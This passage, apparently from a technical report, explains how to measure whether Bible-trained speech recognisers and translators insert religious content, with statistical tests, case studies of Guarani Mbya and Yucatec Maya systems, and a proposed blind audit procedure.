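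Misspellings are harder to handle because MMS can produce words that don't exist. An exact search for *jesus* would miss *jezus*, for example. Allowing one wrong letter would catch it, but would also count *load* as *lord*. A reasonable compromise is to allow one wrong letter only if the misspelled form isn't itself a word in the language, and to publish the counts with and without these near matches.

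## Separating religious leaning from recognition errors and chance

A tester can use a word list to count the religious words in two sets of transcripts, but a higher total in one set may reflect a leaning towards scripture, a difference in accuracy or chance. To tell these apart, the tester has to compare each transcript with what the speaker said, then work out how large a difference chance could produce.

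### Aligning the transcripts

The comparison starts by pairing each word of the output with a word of the reference transcript. The standard program looks for the pairing with the fewest wrong, missing and added words, which are the errors that the word error rate counts. The tester can then sort the religious words into three groups:

- *Correct*: the speaker said the word and the model wrote it.
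- *Wrongly produced*: the model wrote a religious word where the speaker said an ordinary word or nothing.
- *Missed*: the speaker said a religious word and the model wrote an ordinary word or nothing.

A model that writes *lord* for *God* has made a mistake but hasn't added any religious vocabulary, so such cases need a separate count.

Several ways of pairing the model's words with the speaker's often tie for the fewest errors. For example, if someone says "the spirit moved" and the model writes "lord moved", the program can pair *lord* with *spirit* and treat *the* as missing. The error then counts as confusing two religious words. The program can also pair *lord* with *the* and treat *spirit* as missing, which counts as writing one false religious word and missing a real one.

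Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues (2025), in *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems*, give an example of a five-word sentence with 11 equally good pairings. Their program also compares letters, so it tends to pair words that look alike, and it can match one word with part of another. On a score of how closely the paired pieces match, it reached 73.9% for Whisper's Swahili transcripts, compared with 34.4% for a standard word-level program. For English recordings from Common Voice, the scores were 78.8% and 58.9%. They tested only languages in the Latin alphabet, and matching letters wouldn't settle the *spirit* example. A native speaker should therefore read every wrongly produced religious word in its sentence, which is feasible because there should be few.

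### Measuring the leaning

Speech researchers don't seem to have a standard measure of religious leaning, but the aligned transcripts make two simple ones possible. The *false religious word rate* is

$$\text{FRWR} = \frac{\text{religious words wrongly produced}}{\text{non-religious words in the reference}}.$$

The denominator leaves out the religious words that people said, because a model can only produce a false religious word where nobody said a real one.

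The *error asymmetry* compares the two directions of confusion. If $a$ is the number of ordinary words that the model turned into religious ones, and $b$ the number of religious words that it turned into ordinary ones, then

$$A = \frac{a - b}{a + b}.$$

It runs from +1, when every such error adds a religious word, to −1, when every such error removes one.

In an invented example, two teams each test a model on 10,000 words of their own recordings. Each model outputs 40 religious words, and all the errors are substitutions.

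| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Religious words spoken | 20 | 60 |
| Correct | 18 | 38 |
| Missed | 2 | 22 |
| Wrongly produced | 22 | 2 |
| Religious words written | 40 | 40 |
| False rate per 10,000 ordinary words | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Error asymmetry | +0.83 | −0.83 |

Model A adds religious words and Model B removes them, although their totals are the same, which can only happen when the recordings differ. If two models have equal totals on the same recordings, the number of religious words wrongly produced minus the number missed must be the same for both. Equal totals can still hide a difference in how many errors the models make, since one might wrongly produce two religious words and miss two, while the other wrongly produces 40 and misses 40.

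The false rate can mislead when one model is less accurate than the other. In this second invented example, both models transcribe the same 10,000 words, 50 of which are religious:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong words of all kinds | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Religious words missed | 5 | 20 |
| Religious words wrongly produced | 5 | 20 |
| False rate per 10,000 ordinary words | 5.0 | 20.1 |
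| Religious share of all wrong words | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Error asymmetry | 0 | 0 |

Model D's false rate is four times Model C's, but so is its overall error rate. Its mistakes are no more religious than Model C's, and they remove as many religious words as they add. Readers of Model D's transcripts would still see four times as many false religious words, so the false rate matters to users even when training on scripture isn't the cause.

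A neutral model could easily have a negative asymmetry, because recognisers tend to replace rare words with common ones and most religious words are rare in everyday speech. The best baseline is therefore the comparison model's asymmetry on the same recordings, rather than zero. A control list of equally rare non-religious words would also help.

Measures of fairness can also depend on a model's overall accuracy. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) repeatedly trained an English recogniser and divided the error rate of the speaker group with the most errors by that of the group with the fewest. This ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate when they grouped speakers by accent, but close to zero when they grouped them by gender. The accent ratio therefore mostly measured how accurate the model was. A tester who has trained several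 models can likewise check whether the false religious word rate just rises and falls with the overall error rate.

### Four occurrences against none

In Persian, MMS wrote the words for Jesus and spirit four times, while the FLEURS-trained model never did. Two common tests lead to different conclusions about whether chance could explain such a result.

Many linguists would use the log-likelihood ratio, which compares the observed counts $O$ with the counts $E$ expected if both models wrote the words equally often:

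$$G^2 = 2 \sum O \log \frac{O}{E}.$$

If the two sets of transcripts are equally long, each model should have written two of the four occurrences. The four occurrences contribute $2 \times 4 \times \log(4/2) \approx 5.5$, the zero contributes nothing, and the other words contribute almost nothing. A score of 5.5 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50.

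If neither model favours the words, each occurrence is equally likely to come from either model. Four occurrences then have 16 equally likely outcomes, and in two of them all four come from the same model. An exact test therefore gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125.

The log-likelihood test gives a smaller value because it relies on the chi-squared distribution, a smooth curve that fits well only when counts are large. With four occurrences, the exact p-value can only be 0.125, 0.625 or 1, so no split could be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Five against none gives 0.06, so it takes at least six against none to get below the threshold.

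Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, cites a statistics textbook's warning that the log-likelihood test can be unreliable when expected counts are below five, and here they are two. Moore compared the test with an exact calculation on word pairs from 500,000 English and French sentences, and found that likelihood-ratio estimates could understate the number of chance pairings by a factor of about eight. The exact calculation took only 16% longer, so there is little reason to avoid it.

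Some statisticians consider the exact test too cautious. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, defended it and argued that critics focused too much on fixed significance thresholds. A common compromise, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives 0.06 for the Persian words, which is still not strong evidence.

MMS wrote the Persian word for *hand* 15 times as often as the comparison model. The counts must therefore be at least 15 against 1, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.0005 if the occurrences are independent. Chance is a poor explanation for that difference, but a significance test can't show whether scripture, spelling or a difference in accuracy caused it.

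### How much speech a test needs

Rare words require a lot of speech. Suppose a comparison model writes one false religious word per 10,000 words and a Bible-trained model writes two. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 0.05 threshold, the number of words each model must transcribe is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0003}{0.0001^2} \approx 235{,}000.$$

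Another common approximation gives about 230,000. Both assume that each false word occurs independently of the others.

The FLEURS development sets, which Meta used for its word count, are far smaller. They contain 692,000 words or other text units in 102 languages, an average of about 6,800 per language (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *FLEURS*). A tester would need about 35 times as much. Even with the training and test portions included, FLEURS averages only about 78,000 per language.

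In 6,800 words, the two models in this example would write an average of 0.7 and 1.4 false religious words. With a development set of this size, one could reliably detect a difference only if the Bible-trained model wrote about 14 times as many as the other. So even if Meta had found no extra religious words in Persian, that would have been weak evidence that the model doesn't over-produce them.

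Combining languages makes a shift easier to detect. Meta's 51 development sets contain roughly 350,000 words altogether, enough to detect an average doubling across languages if the words were independent. Combining them requires comparable word lists in every language, such as those made from aligned verses, and wouldn't show which languages have the problem.

### Repeated words and repeated sentences

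Occurrences of a word aren't independent, though. Someone who mentions a prophet once will probably do so again, and a model that mistranscribes *profit* as *prophet* may do so throughout a conversation about business. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the name *Matilda* in British fiction, which appears 408 times in books by men and 169 times in books by women. The log-likelihood test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference, but a test that resamples whole books gives 0.78, because all 408 occurrences by men come from a single book.

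FLEURS has this problem because the same sentence can appear up to three times. Conneau and colleagues had three native speakers read each sentence and discarded invalid recordings. If a sentence contains a word that sounds like *Jesus*, the model may make the same mistake for each reader. The four Persian instances could therefore come from two sentences. In that case, the comparison is two sentences against none, and the exact p-value is 0.5. With an average of 2.3 readings per sentence, a tester could need up to 2.3 times as many words as the formula suggests, or about 540,000 per model.

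The usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related recordings. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated two recognisers whose errors were correlated within blocks of 30 recordings, and calculated intervals meant to contain the true difference between them 95% of the time. Resampling single recordings produced intervals that contained it as little as 41% of the time, while resampling whole blocks raised this to about 95%.

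For FLEURS, a block would be a sentence with all its readings. The procedure works like this:

1. For each sentence, record how many false religious words each model wrote and how many ordinary words the reference contains.
2. Draw 150 sentences at random from the 150 in the development set, allowing repeats.
3. Calculate the difference between the models' false rates in this sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

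Both models' results for a sentence stay together, because a hard sentence is likely to be hard for both. If a tester combines languages, a sentence's translations should stay together too, since FLEURS uses the same sentences in every language. A sentence about a temple could cause errors in many of them.

Errors can also be correlated across sentences read by the same speaker. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) presents a method for estimating from the data which recordings belong in the same block, instead of choosing the blocks by judgement.

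Resampling sentences works badly when only a few contain a false religious word. If one model writes one such word in each of four sentences and the comparison model writes none, only about 2% of the samples will miss all four, so the interval excludes zero even though the exact p-value is 0.125. If neither model writes any, every sample gives a difference of zero and the interval has no width.

A permutation test is safer here. *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) describes a test that shuffles whole documents between two collections and counts how often a random division gives a difference at least as large as the real one. To compare two recognisers, the tester can randomly swap their transcripts sentence by sentence, moving all readings of a sentence together. This gives a p-value of 0.125 with four affected sentences and 0.5 with two, the same as the exact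 test.

### Many words and many languages

A tester who checks 50 words in each of 51 languages runs 2,550 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, as many as 128 could come out significant even if no model had any leaning. In Moore's example, an English word and a French word that each occur once in 500,000 sentence pairs have a 0.000002 chance of occurring in the same pair. The collection contained 391 million such word combinations, so about 780 would match by chance.

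The Persian result has a similar problem, because Pratap and colleagues looked closely at the languages with the largest gaps. If the two models together wrote four religious words in each of the 51 languages, and chance alone decided which model wrote each word, MMS would write all four in about three languages on average. There would be a 96% chance of this happening in at least one language.

Two corrections are common:

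- *Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails.
- *The Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that a tester reports as significant. It is less strict, so it suits a search for words that deserve a closer look.

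With one test in each of 51 languages, Holm's method would require at least 11 occurrences against none for the first language to count as significant, and with 2,550 tests it would require at least 17. Permutation tests also need many more shuffles as the number of tests grows, because the smallest two-sided p-value that Mildenberger's method can give with $N$ shuffles is $2/(N+1)$. For 2,550 tests, this means more than 100,000 shuffles.

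Running fewer tests is better. The tester could choose one main measure in advance, such as the false rate for biblical names across all languages, and treat the individual words as clues to what happened. Choosing the measure after seeing the results would bring back the problem, because the tester could pick whichever list had the largest gap.

### Differences between training runs

All these methods treat the two trained models as fixed. They can show that one model writes more false religious words than the other, but not that training on scripture caused the difference, because results also vary between training runs.

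Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times on 460 hours of English audiobooks, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training clips. The six word error rates were within 0.04 points of one another on other audiobooks but differed by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, where the run that did best on audiobooks did worst. Bible-trained models face a similar change when they go from scripture to everyday speech, so two runs with nearly identical error rates on held-out scripture may behave quite differently in use.

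More test recordings won't remove the variation between runs. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for a single run shrank to a ninth of its width, but that variation hardly changed.

The amount of variation is hard to predict. *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports fine-tuning MMS and XLS-R four times on several groups of languages. In one group, the character error rate for the worst language had a standard deviation of 2.1 points with MMS and 15.0 with XLS-R. In another, the figures were 1.6 and 1.0. None of these studies counted religious words, so we don't know how much the false religious word rate varies between runs.

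With few runs, even a consistent result can fall short of statistical significance. In *Seeds Before Objectives*, Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognisers for Garhwali, a language of northern India, on 8.8 hours of speech with five seeds. Standard CTC did better than a variant called focal CTC with every seed. But the best focal run got 46.8% of the words wrong, slightly better than the standard model's average of 47.0%, so a single lucky run could have made focal CTC look better.

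Even five wins out of five give an exact p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs of runs. Batra and colleagues' correction for three comparisons raises that minimum to 0.1875. A tester who uses this test to compare one scripture model with one secular model needs at least six pairs to get a p-value below 0.05.

Training three models at each of five proportions of scripture avoids this limit because the tester can compare all 15 at once. There are about 168 million ways to assign the 15 results to the five proportions, so a steady rise across the proportions could produce a very small p-value. If the runs share seeds, the tester should shuffle results only among models with the same seed, which leaves fewer arrangements but still enough for a small p-value.

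### Showing that a difference is small enough

A test can miss a real difference. In English, neither of Meta's models wrote *christ* or *lord*. When a word never appears in $n$ independent words, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about $3/n$. If the English development set has about 7,900 words, MMS could write *lord* up to 3.8 times per 10,000 words in similar speech. If each sentence counts as one observation instead, up to 2% of similar sentences could contain it.

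To claim that a model has no meaningful leaning, the tester needs an *equivalence test*. The tester sets a margin beforehand, which is the largest excess that would be tolerable, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models must lie entirely within that margin on both sides of zero, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 0.05 level.

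Suppose the margin is two extra false religious words per 10,000. These intervals are invented:

| 90% interval for the excess per 10,000 words | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.5 to 1.2 | No difference detected, and any excess is tolerable |
| 0.3 to 1.4 | A real excess, but a tolerable one |
| −1.0 to 5.0 | No difference detected, but the excess could be too large |
| 2.5 to 6.0 | The excess is too large |

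An ordinary significance test would give the first and third rows the same result, since both intervals include zero. It would also flag the second row as a problem, even though the excess is below the limit the tester had agreed to accept.

Pratap and colleagues gave neither a margin nor an interval for their average gap of 0.7 percentage points, so "slight" is their judgement of its size rather than a test result. A margin of 0.7 points would be far too large for a list of clearly religious words, because it would allow 70 extra religious words per 10,000 words.

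The right margin depends on how people will use the transcripts. A margin of one per ten thousand words would allow about one extra religious word in a little over an hour of fast reading. This might be acceptable in subtitles but not in a court record, where a single invented reference to God could change how a reader sees a witness. The people whose speech the system will transcribe should have a say in setting the margin.

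Testing a strict margin requires a lot of transcribed speech. If both models have a true rate of one false religious word per 10,000, a tester needs about 43,000 independent words per model for an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than two per 10,000. A margin of one per 10,000 requires about 171,000. Most languages that depend on Bible recordings don't have that much transcribed everyday speech.

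## Reading outputs for religious content

Some religious contamination contains no religious words, so a tester has to read whole outputs to find it. Nobody seems to have published such a check for a speech recogniser, but two studies have looked for biblical phrases and ideas in machine translation. They are only indirect evidence about recognisers, because a translation model generates new sentences and can probably add biblical text that isn't in the input more easily than a recogniser can.

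The difference matters less when developers combine the two systems. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator for more than 1,600 languages that could translate the transcripts from Omnilingual ASR. Someone who saw only the translation would get the errors of both systems.

### Bible data in a Guarani Mbya translator

For *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) built translators from Guarani Mbya into English while working with an Indigenous community in São Paulo. Guarani Mbya has roughly 6,000 to 8,000 speakers in Brazil. They call the Bible "culturally toxic" for many Indigenous peoples, though not for everyone, because it has a history of violence and forced conversion among them.

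They fine-tuned an existing German-to-English translator on two kinds of data. The first, which they call the dictionary data, was 3,155 sentence pairs from a dictionary, school texts and traditional stories. The second was 6,340 verses of the New Testament. For testing, they set aside 300 sentences from the dictionary data and the whole Gospel of Matthew.

The table gives average BLEU scores. BLEU measures how many short runs of words an output shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

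| Training data | Everyday sentences | Gospel of Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| No Guarani data | 1 | 1 |
| Bible only | 7 | 24 |
| Dictionary only | 11 | 3 |
| Bible first, then dictionary | 15 | 11 |
| Both at once | 15 | 28 |
| Bible in 39 Indigenous languages | 6 | 16 |
| Bible in 39 languages, then dictionary | 15 | 8 |

The model trained only on the Bible translated everyday sentences poorly, but adding the Bible to the dictionary data raised the score from 11 to 15. A second measure, which compares runs of letters instead of words, gave much the same ranking. Adding verses from the other 38 languages did not improve results on everyday sentences.

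More everyday data might have helped as much as the verses did. When the team trained on 1,500 dictionary pairs instead of the full set, the score fell from 11 to 8. If the score kept rising at that rate, about 2,000 more everyday pairs would add the same four points as the 6,340 verses. This is a guess based on a short trend, but 2,000 sentences is a realistic number to commission.

### What the team found in 300 outputs

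Domingues and colleagues then read all 300 outputs that the model trained on both at once gave for the everyday sentences. They compared each output with the expected translation and looked for words such as *Jesus*, *God* and *disciples*. They also searched the internet for some suspicious phrases.

They flagged 14 outputs (4.7%) as possibly contaminated, of which two (0.7%) named Jesus. With 300 sentences, the 95% intervals are about 2.8% to 7.7% for the first figure and 0.2% to 2.4% for the second. These three examples come from the 14:

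| Expected meaning | Output | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Someone killed three tapirs | "he killed three of the jesus" | The name occurs throughout the New Testament |
| A warning not to spill tea on the bed | "do you not untie the strap of your sandals or sandals?" | John the Baptist says he is unworthy to untie the strap of Jesus's sandals |
| A cable for sawing | "small tree with adjective subordinate prayer" | Probably a Portuguese grammar term |

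The phrase about sandals best shows what a word count would miss. None of its words is religious, but it closely follows a verse in Mark, Luke and John, all of which were in the training data. Another output has a stone coming out of a tomb where the original has a man opening a door in a cliff.

The "prayer" is much less convincing. In Portuguese grammar, an *oração subordinada adjetiva* is a relative clause, and *oração* also means "prayer". The commercial service that translated the dictionary from Portuguese into English probably translated a grammatical label word for word. If so, this output came from the dictionary, not the Bible.

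A sentence about birds singing is harder to classify. The translator produced "and the one who drinks the spirit remains in it", which the team compared with a verse in John about eating Jesus's flesh and drinking his blood. But the Guarani sentence describes the singing with a form of *nhe'ẽ*, which can mean speech, birdsong or soul. A translator trained on the word mainly through scripture would tend to output *spirit*, much as a recogniser might output *prophet* for *profit*. Bible training could still be the cause, but the error would be a mistranslated word rather than an added idea with no basis in the input.

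Domingues and colleagues call the biblical connection questionable for several of the others, including "if i die, i die" and "bagel of dust". If we count only the two mentions of Jesus, plus the sandals and the tomb, the rate is 1.3%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 3.4%.

#### The missing comparison

The readers knew which model had produced each output, and this may have influenced their judgments. The team published three of the models' translations of 15 randomly selected sentences. It marked biblical content in all 15 outputs of the Bible-only model, even "when he came to my house, he saw me". It marked none in the outputs of the dictionary-only model, even though these included "has a lot of faith in him" and "if you guys believe me, i will believe you". That model was fine-tuned without Bible verses, so they can't be the reason for those two outputs.

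The team gives no count for all 300 outputs of the dictionary-only model, so we don't know how many a reader would flag when the model has had no Bible training. If blind readers flagged 14 outputs from the combined model and four from the dictionary-only model, and never flagged both translations of the same sentence, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.03. If they flagged five from the dictionary-only model, the p-value would be 0.06. Five in 300 is quite possible, since a suspicious reader could flag two of the 15 published outputs.

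The dictionary may also contain religious language. Its compiler, Robert Dooley, worked for SIL, a Christian organisation known for Bible translation. Any example sentences could mention Jesus or prayer, which is another reason to check the dictionary-only model.

Even so, Bible training is the most likely explanation for the sandals and the tomb, since both outputs resemble specific passages in the model's training data. The study is good evidence that contamination can happen, though it provides little evidence of how often.

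It also leaves open whether the order of training matters. The model trained on the Bible first did as well on everyday sentences as the one trained on both at once, but much worse on Matthew (11 against 28). The second stage of training therefore seems to have overwritten some of what the model learned from scripture. It may have overwritten the contamination too, but that is a guess, because Domingues and colleagues reported a full reading of the outputs only for the model trained on both at once.

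### Automatic measures of drift

Reading outputs takes time, so a researcher with many models may want a program to do some of it. *On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, applies two automatic measures to translations from Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, into Spanish. The author fine-tuned two models under seven conditions that varied the amount of Bible data and its share of the training data, from 0% to 100%. TowerInstruct is a language model with seven billion parameters that its developers adapted for translation, and T5S is a Spanish text-generation model.

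Translation quality fell as the share of Bible data rose, steadily for TowerInstruct and slightly irregularly for T5S. Using larger quantities of mostly biblical data helped neither model. But the meaning of the outputs hardly moved towards biblical Spanish, except when T5S was trained only on a subset of the Bible.

#### Sentence embeddings

The thesis measured this movement with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes for a sentence, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The network here was BETO, a Spanish language model. The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine similarity,

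$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. To look for drift, a tester can calculate how similar a model's outputs are to a set of Bible verses, then see whether the similarity rises with the share of Bible data in training.

Measuring how similar outputs are to scripture can detect religious ideas in new wording, which a list of words or phrases can't. But averaging the similarities hides rare cases. Suppose 14 of 300 outputs are contaminated, and each is 0.3 closer to scripture than it should be. The average over all 300 would rise by 0.014, which most people would call negligible. If only two outputs were contaminated, say by mentions of Jesus, it would rise by 0.002. Models like BETO also tend to give fairly high similarities even to unrelated sentences, which makes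 a difference harder to detect.

A change in similarity doesn't show what changed, either. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent* (2025), a study of bias in translation, gives two examples of translations scored for similarity to their references. In one, which scored 0.617, the translator changed "pasture fence project" to "fence pasture project" and "fundamental" to "elementary". In the other, which scored 0.747, a Russian sentence about a church on a riverbank became one about a temple. Human annotators and a language model both flagged the second translation for religion but not the first, although the first was a harmless rewording that was less similar to its reference.

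Embeddings are therefore more useful for deciding what to read first. A tester could rank the outputs by similarity to the closest Bible verse and have people read the top 100, along with the top 100 from the comparison model.

#### Runs of words

The thesis's other measure uses the log-likelihood ratio, which linguists also apply to single words, to find n-grams (short runs of words) that are much more common in the Bible than in other Spanish. A program can then count these n-grams in each model's outputs.

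A good phrase to search for would be *en verdad os digo* ("truly I tell you"), which Jesus says often in some Spanish Bibles. Others have *de cierto os digo*, so the list of phrases has to come from the version used in training. A single changed word also prevents a match, and weak translators change many words. In English, for example, "strap of your sandals" would not match a list that has only "strap of his sandals". Short phrases such as "he said to them" match easily but occur in all kinds of stories.

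For Mexican languages, a much simpler check might work. Many Spanish Bibles address groups as *vosotros*, a form Mexicans rarely use outside church or literature. If a model fine-tuned on such a Bible wrote *vosotros* in sentences about shopping, a program could quickly find every case. That would show a biblical style rather than religious content, but speakers would notice it immediately.

### Why the two studies may differ

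The results conflict less than they appear to, because Domingues and colleagues counted individual outputs, while the thesis looked for a general shift in meaning. A translator could produce a biblical phrase in one sentence out of 20 without noticeably changing the average.

Both studies also found the clearest effect in a model fine-tuned on the Bible alone. For T5S, this was the only condition with noticeable drift. The Bible-only Guarani model turned a question about whether someone's father was at home into "but what do you want me to do for you". Verses still made up two thirds of the mixed Guarani model's training pairs.

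Translation quality may matter too. In *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024) had people rate the usefulness of the dictionary-only Guarani translator's 300 outputs, and about 40% were rated "very wrong". The combined model was better, but it still often failed to capture a sentence's meaning, and its output then defaulted to wording that training had made likely. Its 14 flagged outputs have an average BLEU score of about 9, compared with 15 for all 300. The lower score fits this explanation, although an invented biblical phrase would lower a sentence's score anyway.

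TowerInstruct has more than 20 times as many parameters as the Guarani translator. A larger model could have relied less on the fine-tuning data to write ordinary Spanish, but the two studies differ in too many ways for us to attribute the result to size.

The opposite effects on translation quality probably have a simpler cause. Domingues and colleagues added verses to a fixed, very small amount of everyday data, so the model trained on more text. When testers raise the Bible's share of a training set of fixed size, they must remove everyday sentences. Work on Guinea-Bissau Creole shows how valuable those sentences are. In *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) trained translation models on about 36,000 passages from the Bible and a Jehovah's Witnesses magazine, and got an average BLEU score of 4.2 on everyday sentences.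 Adding as few as 300 dictionary sentences raised the score by at least four points.

A few hundred everyday sentences might also reduce contamination, but Rowe and colleagues measured only quality. To test this, someone would need to read the outputs before and after.

### A blind audit

It would be better to hide from readers which model produced each output and to include outputs from a comparison model. The same procedure works for translation and recognition models, with a few changes.

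1. *Choose everyday input.* A test on scripture can't reveal contamination, because biblical phrases are correct there. Vashai and Maiti (2026), in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul-English*, tested their translator on sentences from the same mostly biblical collection that they had used for training. With the smaller of their two models, the sentences that scored well often contained "common biblical formulae", which in that test counted as success.
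2. *Mix the outputs.* The tester runs the Bible-trained model and the comparison model on the same input, adds some correct human translations or transcripts, removes all labels and shuffles everything.
3. *Have at least two people read each output separately.* They first judge it without seeing the input, then see the input and decide whether it explains the religious content.
4. *Search the training text for matching verses.* The program should search for every output, not just the flagged ones.
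5. *Reveal the labels and compare the models.*

Rowe and colleagues used a version of the second step, having a native speaker rate their translations for fluency and accuracy. For each direction of translation, the speaker rated 25 outputs from each of two models and 10 human translations as a control. In an audit of religious content, the human translations would show how often readers see scripture where there is none. If readers flag 2% of the human translations, a rate of 4.7% for a model is less alarming.

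Readers may still guess which model is which if one makes far more mistakes than the other. A second comparison model, trained on less data so that it makes about as many mistakes as the Bible-trained one, would help prevent this.

#### The coding guide

The readers need written rules before they start, because people disagree about what sounds biblical. This guide would cover most of the Guarani examples:

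| Code | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Names a religious figure, practice or belief that is missing from the input | Jesus in a sentence about tapirs |
| Traceable | Has no explicit term, but follows a particular passage | The strap of the sandals |
| Wrong sense | Gives a religious meaning to an ambiguous word in the input | *Spirit* for birdsong |
| Style only | Sounds like an old Bible but adds no religious idea | "And so it was that he went to the market" |
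| None | Anything else, including nonsense | "A bagel of dust" |

The tester can then report each code separately instead of counting a mention of Jesus and a strange bagel together. At least one reader should know the Bible well, since someone who doesn't would mistake the sandals for nonsense. If the output is in a small language, that reader should know the local translation.

A language model could apply the same guide to thousands of outputs as a first pass. The tester would have to check a sample of its decisions, including outputs it didn't flag, because the model may miss the wording of a Guarani Bible more often than it misses famous English verses.

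#### Agreement between readers

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most outputs are harmless. Suppose two people read 600 outputs, each flags 20, and they agree on 12 of those. They give the same answer for 584 outputs, or 97%. But two people who each flagged 20 at random would agree on nearly 94%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.973 - 0.936}{1 - 0.936} \approx 0.59.$$

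Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.59 is only moderate. The readers should discuss the cases they disagree on, and the tester should report the result before and after the discussion.

#### Searching for verses

The search should use the exact translation in the training data. The Guarani models trained only on the New Testament, so "if i die, i die" can't come from the book of Esther, where the queen says "if I perish, I perish". Paul's letter to the Romans, which was in the training data, has "if we die, we die to the Lord". That is a possible source, but not a close match.

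Any short phrase will match something in nearly 8,000 verses, so searching only for suspicious phrases, as Domingues and colleagues did, makes coincidences look like confirmation. If the program searches for every output from both models, the comparison model's matches show how often matches occur by chance. The tester could, for example, compare the longest run of words that each output shares with any verse. A passage that appears in several gospels should count as one match.

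#### Changes for speech recognisers

With a recogniser, the tester can skip most of the reading, because words the speaker said aren't contamination. A program can align each transcript with the reference and pick out stretches where at least three words in a row are wrong or added. The counts already cover single words. The readers should also listen to the recording, because a phrase that sounds like what the speaker said may be a mishearing.

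Roughly 310 outputs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between contamination rates of 4.7% and 1%. If contamination is rarer in recognisers, the audit has to be larger. Detecting a difference between 0.7% and 0.1% would take about 1,700 outputs per model, and more if many of them come from the same speakers.

### Who decides how much is acceptable

An audit can estimate how often a system produces biblical phrases, but the people who use the language have to judge whether that is too often. Domingues and colleagues say the decision belongs to the Guarani. If a community urgently needs a translator, the researchers would offer the combined model to members who understand the risk, and monitor its outputs. They advise against giving it to the general public, especially non-Indigenous people, because it could misrepresent Guarani culture. For public use, they prefer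 the dictionary-only model, even though it is less accurate.

They also suggest filtering out translations that contain typical biblical words. Such a filter would have caught the two mentions of Jesus but not the sandals, and it would have to allow a correct translation of a Guarani speaker who really was talking about Jesus.

In the end, the team used the dictionary-only translator in a writing assistant for students at a Guarani high school. After several months, the community asked the researchers to suspend the work while it discussed how to continue. According to Pinhanez and colleagues, the community was concerned about exposing its language and culture to the internet. An audit can't resolve that concern, which arose even though the translator had no Bible data.

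The team later became more cautious about the data. Pinhanez and colleagues recommend against using problematic sources, and would put Bible data into a working system only with the community's explicit agreement. They also improved a translator for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language, by removing about 6% of a non-biblical training set and correcting errors in about another 10%. The average BLEU score rose from 18.9 to 38.6, although they cleaned the test sentences too, which probably accounts for part of the gain. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) cites the Guarani study as a reason for leaving religious texts out of its training data.

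The 84 speakers surveyed for the Yucatec Maya thesis broadly supported machine translation, but were concerned about who controls the data, training data with a colonial history, and outsiders extracting their knowledge. A survey of this size can't show how common these concerns are among the language's hundreds of thousands of speakers. Like Hutchinson's objections, the concerns don't depend on how many biblical phrases a translation system produces.

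History explains some of this. Domingues and colleagues quote the Dakota author Nunpa, who calls the Bible "a tool for the colonization process". In Yucatán, Spanish missionaries changed the Maya language by inventing words for Catholic ideas and giving existing words new meanings. But according to the Wikipedia article *Yucatec Maya language*, Maya speakers later used this altered language for their own purposes, including resistance to colonial rule. A phrase that missionaries introduced may now be ordinary Maya, in which case a reader would be wrong to flag it as foreign.

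Many speakers of these languages are also Christians. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge that the Bible is sacred to some members of Indigenous communities. These people may not object to an occasional verse, but a garbled one may bother them more than it would anyone else. "He killed three of the jesus" could offend a Guarani Christian as well as a Guarani who rejects the missions.

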